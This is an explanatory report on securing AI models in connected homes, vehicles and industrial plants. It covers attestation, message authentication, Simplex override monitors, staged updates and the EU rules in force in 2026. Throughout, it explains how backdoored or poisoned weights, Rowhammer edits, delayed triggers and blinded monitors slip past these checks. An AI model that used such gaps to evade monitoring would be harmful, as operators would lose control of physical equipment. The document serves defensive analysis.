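In *remote attestation*, a device proves to another machine what it is running. The manufacturer's server sends the hub a random number. A protected part of the hub's chip signs this number together with fingerprints of the software and model the hub has loaded, and the server compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't record a valid answer and reuse it after altering the model. Dang and colleagues recommend a lightweight form of attestation close to the devices, since many have little memory or power.

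In Agyemang and colleagues' experiment on Apple's software, a restart restored the sealed original, which partly supports these methods, but the experiment didn't measure how hard the seal is to break. Nothing checked the weights while the phone was using them, so a Rowhammer attack could change them in memory. The stored file would keep its valid signature, and an attestation based on what the hub had loaded would still look correct. Detecting the change would require repeated checks of the weights in memory.

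A signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since the manufacturer signed it. If a supplier had already planted a backdoor, or someone had poisoned the training data, the manufacturer would sign the corrupted weights and every hub would accept them. Attestation would then confirm that all ten thousand hubs were running the same corrupted model. Signing only the language model would also leave soft prompts unchecked, and the backdoor in the robot planner was in a soft prompt.

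A signature also does not help when an intact model receives a misleading input, such as a forged report that the phone is at home.

These methods also work poorly for models that change. If the hub learns from residents' corrections, its weights will no longer match the fingerprint by the next day. The manufacturer can sign the learning program instead, but that doesn't protect the model from poisoned corrections. Giving every device a slightly different model, as in the VeilNN experiments, would require a separate fingerprint for each one.

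Checking also takes time. A device that reads 200 megabytes per second needs 20 seconds to fingerprint a four-gigabyte model each time it starts. A check may also leave residents without heating control even without an attack, if a power cut damages the file during an update and the hub refuses to load it.

### Checking messages and limiting who may send them

An attacker who can't alter the model may try to forge its messages. *Authentication* lets the lock check who sent a message. Suppose the hub and the lock share a secret key. The hub uses the key to compute a short code from each message and sends the code with it. The lock repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Without the key, an attacker can't write a valid "open" message or turn a "close" into an "open".

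The attacker could still record a genuine "open" message and send it again at night, which is called a *replay*. To prevent this, the hub can number its messages. If the last message the lock accepted was number 1,042, the lock rejects any later message with that number or a lower one. This doesn't stop an attacker who blocks message 1,043 before it reaches the lock and delivers it hours later, because the lock has never received it. The hub could solve that problem by adding the time of sending to each message, if the lock rejected anything more than 30 seconds old, but both devices would need accurate clocks. A lock whose clock ran a minute fast would refuse every genuine command.

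Replay is harder to prevent in joint training when devices send updates at different times, because the server has to accept some old updates from slow devices. Dang and colleagues list replay among the resulting risks.

*Authorisation* limits what each genuine sender may do. The heating controller needs to send motion readings to the hub, but it doesn't need to command the lock. The problem with the DJI vacuums arose because the system checked identity but not permission.

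Limiting how many contacts each machine has can also lower R below the contagion threshold of 1. If a bad message succeeds with probability 0.1, cutting each machine's contacts from 20 to 5 lowers R from 2 to 0.5. This works less well for a hub, because it needs permission to command every device in the home.

Most of the evidence comes from systems that lacked authentication, replay protection and authorisation. These checks target the kinds of improper message that the broker accepted in the home that Zhan and colleagues tested, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with them in place.

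None of these checks stops a compromised member with valid credentials. If an attacker has manipulated the hub's model, the hub uses its own key to send a new, correctly numbered "open" message to a lock it has permission to open. A car that signs a false position or a robot that repeats a false claim also passes the checks. Catching these messages would require a check on their content, such as robust aggregation for training updates or the claim-checking gate for robots.

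Dang and colleagues suggest screening for unusual messages at gateways, where one machine can compare data from many devices. But false alarms can overwhelm such a system. Suppose a gateway screens 10,000 commands a day, wrongly flags 1% of them and catches 90% of real attacks, which happen once a month. In 30 days it raises 3,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so about one alarm in 3,300 is real. CISA warns that alarm errors can distract operators, lead to further mistakes and cause unnecessary shutdowns.

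### A simple controller that overrides the model

The Simplex design guards against a model's errors by pairing the model with a much simpler controller that engineers can prove safe under stated conditions. A monitor lets the model run the machine until the machine approaches the limit of what the simple controller could still correct, then switches to that controller. The switch doesn't depend on why the model is wrong, so the same design can protect against a bit flip, a backdoor or an adversarial example.

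For example, suppose a model drives a car towards a stationary lorry. The simple controller can only brake, and the monitor hands over to it when the distance to the lorry falls to

d = v × (c + t) + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, c is the time between the monitor's checks, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow the car. At 20 m per second (72 km/h), with a check every 0.1 seconds, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m per second squared, d is 12 + 33.3, or about 45 m. The formula assumes a constant speed until the brakes act, so a real monitor would need an extra margin for a car that is accelerating. The model can control steering and braking at greater distances, but it can't prevent the stop.

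The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If ice halves the braking rate, the car needs about 79 m, and a monitor that still uses 45 m will act too late. The monitor also needs a reliable distance measurement. If it gets this from the model's list of objects, an attack that hides the lorry from the model hides it from the monitor too. A separate radar would remove that shared weakness, but it could have flaws of its own.

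Simplex predates today's learned controllers. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha illustrated it with the Boeing 777, which could fall back on simpler control laws based on those of the older 747. The example is a precedent for keeping a simple backup, but it doesn't show how well one works against an attacker. For device networks, the closest evidence is Huang, Cardenas and Baldick's grid simulation, where automatic protections prevented complete blackouts in many attacks. In several other simulations, researchers switched the protections off to observe the attack, so the results can't show how well an independent override works.

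An attacker can also target the override. Chigullapally and colleagues describe Triton, malware that attacked the separate safety systems used in industrial plants. The simple controller therefore needs its own protection and shouldn't accept updates or commands from the model it supervises.

A Simplex monitor also misses harmful behaviour that stays within its limits. A car that brakes for no reason never comes too close to the vehicle ahead, but the driver behind may hit it. With stricter limits, the monitor will often interrupt a model that was right.

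### Limits on actuators and human confirmation

A cheaper safeguard is to build a fixed limit into the actuator or the circuit that drives it. A boiler's thermostat can cap the water temperature whatever the hub sends, and a lock can require a PIN after midnight. The limit works even if an attacker controls the model, the hub and the network, as long as nobody can change it remotely.

Fixed limits don't stop a harmful command that is within the permitted range. The inverter that made a whole local grid unstable had received a permitted setting. Limits on single devices also don't limit the combined effect of a fleet. A million water heaters can each stay within their rated power and still overload the grid by switching on together.

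Human confirmation can catch commands that are permitted but make no sense. CISA advises industrial operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The main weakness of human confirmation, as the Gemini attacks show, is that people may say yes without knowing what they are confirming. A separate screen on which ordinary software displays the exact command would be harder to misuse than a question written by the model.

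Confirmation also takes too long for some devices, and it can fail when many devices need it at once. Waymo's remote staff couldn't keep up with confirmation requests during San Francisco's power cut.

### Separate networks

A model that only gives advice doesn't need a connection for sending commands. CISA recommends that industrial plants push data from the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the control network. A maintenance model can then use a pump's vibration readings to predict when the pump will fail, but an attacker who takes over the model has no direct route to the pump.

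The attacker could still make the model report that a failing pump is healthy. If the staff believe it, the pump breaks down even though the model sent no command. CISA suggests training staff to compare a model's output with other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can hear and feel at the machine.

Separation works only if it covers every connection, including short-range wireless like that used in the DARKNAVY demonstration. It would also fail if technicians installed an infected update on both sides.

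Separate networks may still depend on each other for business reasons. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline hit the company's business computers, but the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Chigullapally and colleagues note that the shutdown disrupted fuel supplies across the US East Coast. Separation is most useful if the plant can keep running while the business network is down.

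### Updating 100,000 devices in stages

A *staged update* limits how many devices receive a faulty model before anyone notices. Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 hubs and sends a new version to 1% of them, then to 10% in total, and finally to all of them. It waits three days after each of the first two steps, and stops if it notices a fault:

| When the manufacturer notices the fault | Hubs that have received it |
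|---|---|
| First stage | 1,000 |
| Second stage | 10,000 |
| After the full release | 100,000 |

Noticing the fault at the first stage instead of the second spares 9,000 homes. Whether this happens depends on how often the fault shows itself. If each affected hub has a probability f of failing visibly on a given day, the chance of at least one visible failure among n hubs in three days is

1 − (1 − f)³ⁿ

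| Visible failures per hub per day | Chance of at least one in the first stage | Chance of at least one in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 26% |
| None until an attacker uses a trigger | 0% | 0% |

Staging is therefore good at catching faults that are common and obvious. It does not protect against a backdoor that the attacker triggers only after all 100,000 hubs have the new model. A single failure may not raise suspicion either. If 1,000 hubs already give about 33 false "Home" outputs a day by accident, an update that doubled the rate would stand out within a day, but one that added two errors a day might not.

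The CrowdStrike failure is the clearest real case for releasing updates in stages. If the company had sent the faulty file first to 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing this kind of file in stages.

After noticing a fault, the manufacturer needs to be able to return devices to the previous version, which is called a *rollback*. A device can avoid repeated crashes like those in the CrowdStrike failure if it keeps the old version in separate storage and returns to it automatically when the new one fails to start.

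But an old version also has a valid signature, so an attacker might use the rollback to bring back a flaw the manufacturer has already fixed. Devices can prevent this by storing the lowest version number they will accept. If the manufacturer raises that number before the new version has proved reliable, though, devices can no longer roll back to the old one.

Staging also delays genuine repairs. In this example, 9,000 hubs wait three days for an update and 90,000 wait six. If the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the wait could do more harm than a faulty update. The wait may be much longer in industry. Chigullapally and colleagues point out that updating often means stopping production, so operators postpone or skip updates.

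### Running without the model

When other safeguards fail, operators may have to switch the model off. CISA advises them to make sure any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises buyers to agree with suppliers on when they can disable AI features.

Alotaibi distinguishes a *robust* system, which keeps working through a limited disturbance, from a *resilient* one, which may lose performance but recovers. Plotting performance over time shows how much performance was lost in total. For example, a factory that runs by hand at 60% of normal output for ten hours loses the equivalent of four hours' production. If it had no manual mode and had to stop, it would lose all ten hours' production.

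Manual operation depends on people who still know how to do it. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose these skills, so plant operators have to practise while the model is working well. Some devices also have no safe manual mode. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can't take over, and stopping the car can be dangerous too, as it was in Wuhan.

### The rules in December 2026

Two European laws apply to many connected devices, but most of their requirements don't apply yet. The main standard and the guidance from CISA and its partners are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The four differ in how directly they deal with a manipulated model:

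| Rule | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Mainly the device, including unauthorised changes to its stored model |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Manipulated models, but only in high-risk systems |
| ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Manipulated models, from design and training to disposal |
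| Guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary guidance | Manipulated models and the industrial equipment around them |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a network, though cars have separate rules. Manufacturers must protect stored data, commands and programs against changes the user hasn't authorised, and the product must report any corruption. These rules would cover someone editing a model's weights on a hub. The act also requires access controls, logs of relevant activity, secure updates and a list of software components.

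The act's technical requirements don't mention poisoned training data or adversarial examples. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which could include known backdoors, but a product with an undiscovered backdoor could still comply. The act also requires products to limit how much they reduce the availability of other devices' services. This requirement applies more clearly to a hub that floods a network with traffic than to one that sends a false "Home" message.

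Since September, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products sold before the act's main requirements apply. The European Commission planned to open a single reporting platform that month. These reports could eventually help fill the gap in the incident record. But manufacturers have to report only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw, and a manipulated model may leave no such evidence.

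The AI Act deals with manipulated models more directly. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, address attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning and model evasion, which covers adversarial examples. The firm adds that the act does little to explain these attacks or what counts as appropriate.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. Its robustness requirement covers errors and faults, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems, while its cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change what a system does. If Article 15 applied to the example hub, a cat that opened the door by accident would be a robustness problem, and a burglar who produced the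 same reading on purpose would be a cybersecurity problem. They also point out that the article regulates whole systems, while most technical research concerns models. The company that sells the complete system is therefore responsible for its security even if another company trained the model.

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, which include safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Models already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

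Many of the devices in the experiments may fall outside Article 15. The July regulation moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, to its own safety law, with equivalent AI requirements due by August 2028. Cars come under separate vehicle rules. The regulation's explanatory text excludes AI meant only for convenience or better performance from the definition of a safety function. This probably excludes the example hub, and perhaps a traffic-light controller designed to shorten queues. But any component whose malfunction endangers people or property still counts as a safety component, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules just by describing a dangerous product as a convenience.

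The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act overlap for high-risk AI in connected products. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A manufacturer that secured the device but ignored poisoning would have difficulty showing this. Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply.

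ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed its baseline from a UK government code of practice that CISA also recommends. The baseline covers training data, suppliers, testing and monitoring. Developers who follow it publish fingerprints of the model components they share. These fingerprints would help a hub's manufacturer detect a file that somebody altered after release, but not one that was already corrupt.

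The guidance from CISA and its partners lists manipulated data, models and deployment software as risks, along with prompt injection. Much of its advice concerns the plant around the model, including separate networks, human control and a way to keep running without AI. An operator can follow this advice without knowing how the model works or whether its supplier trained it safely.
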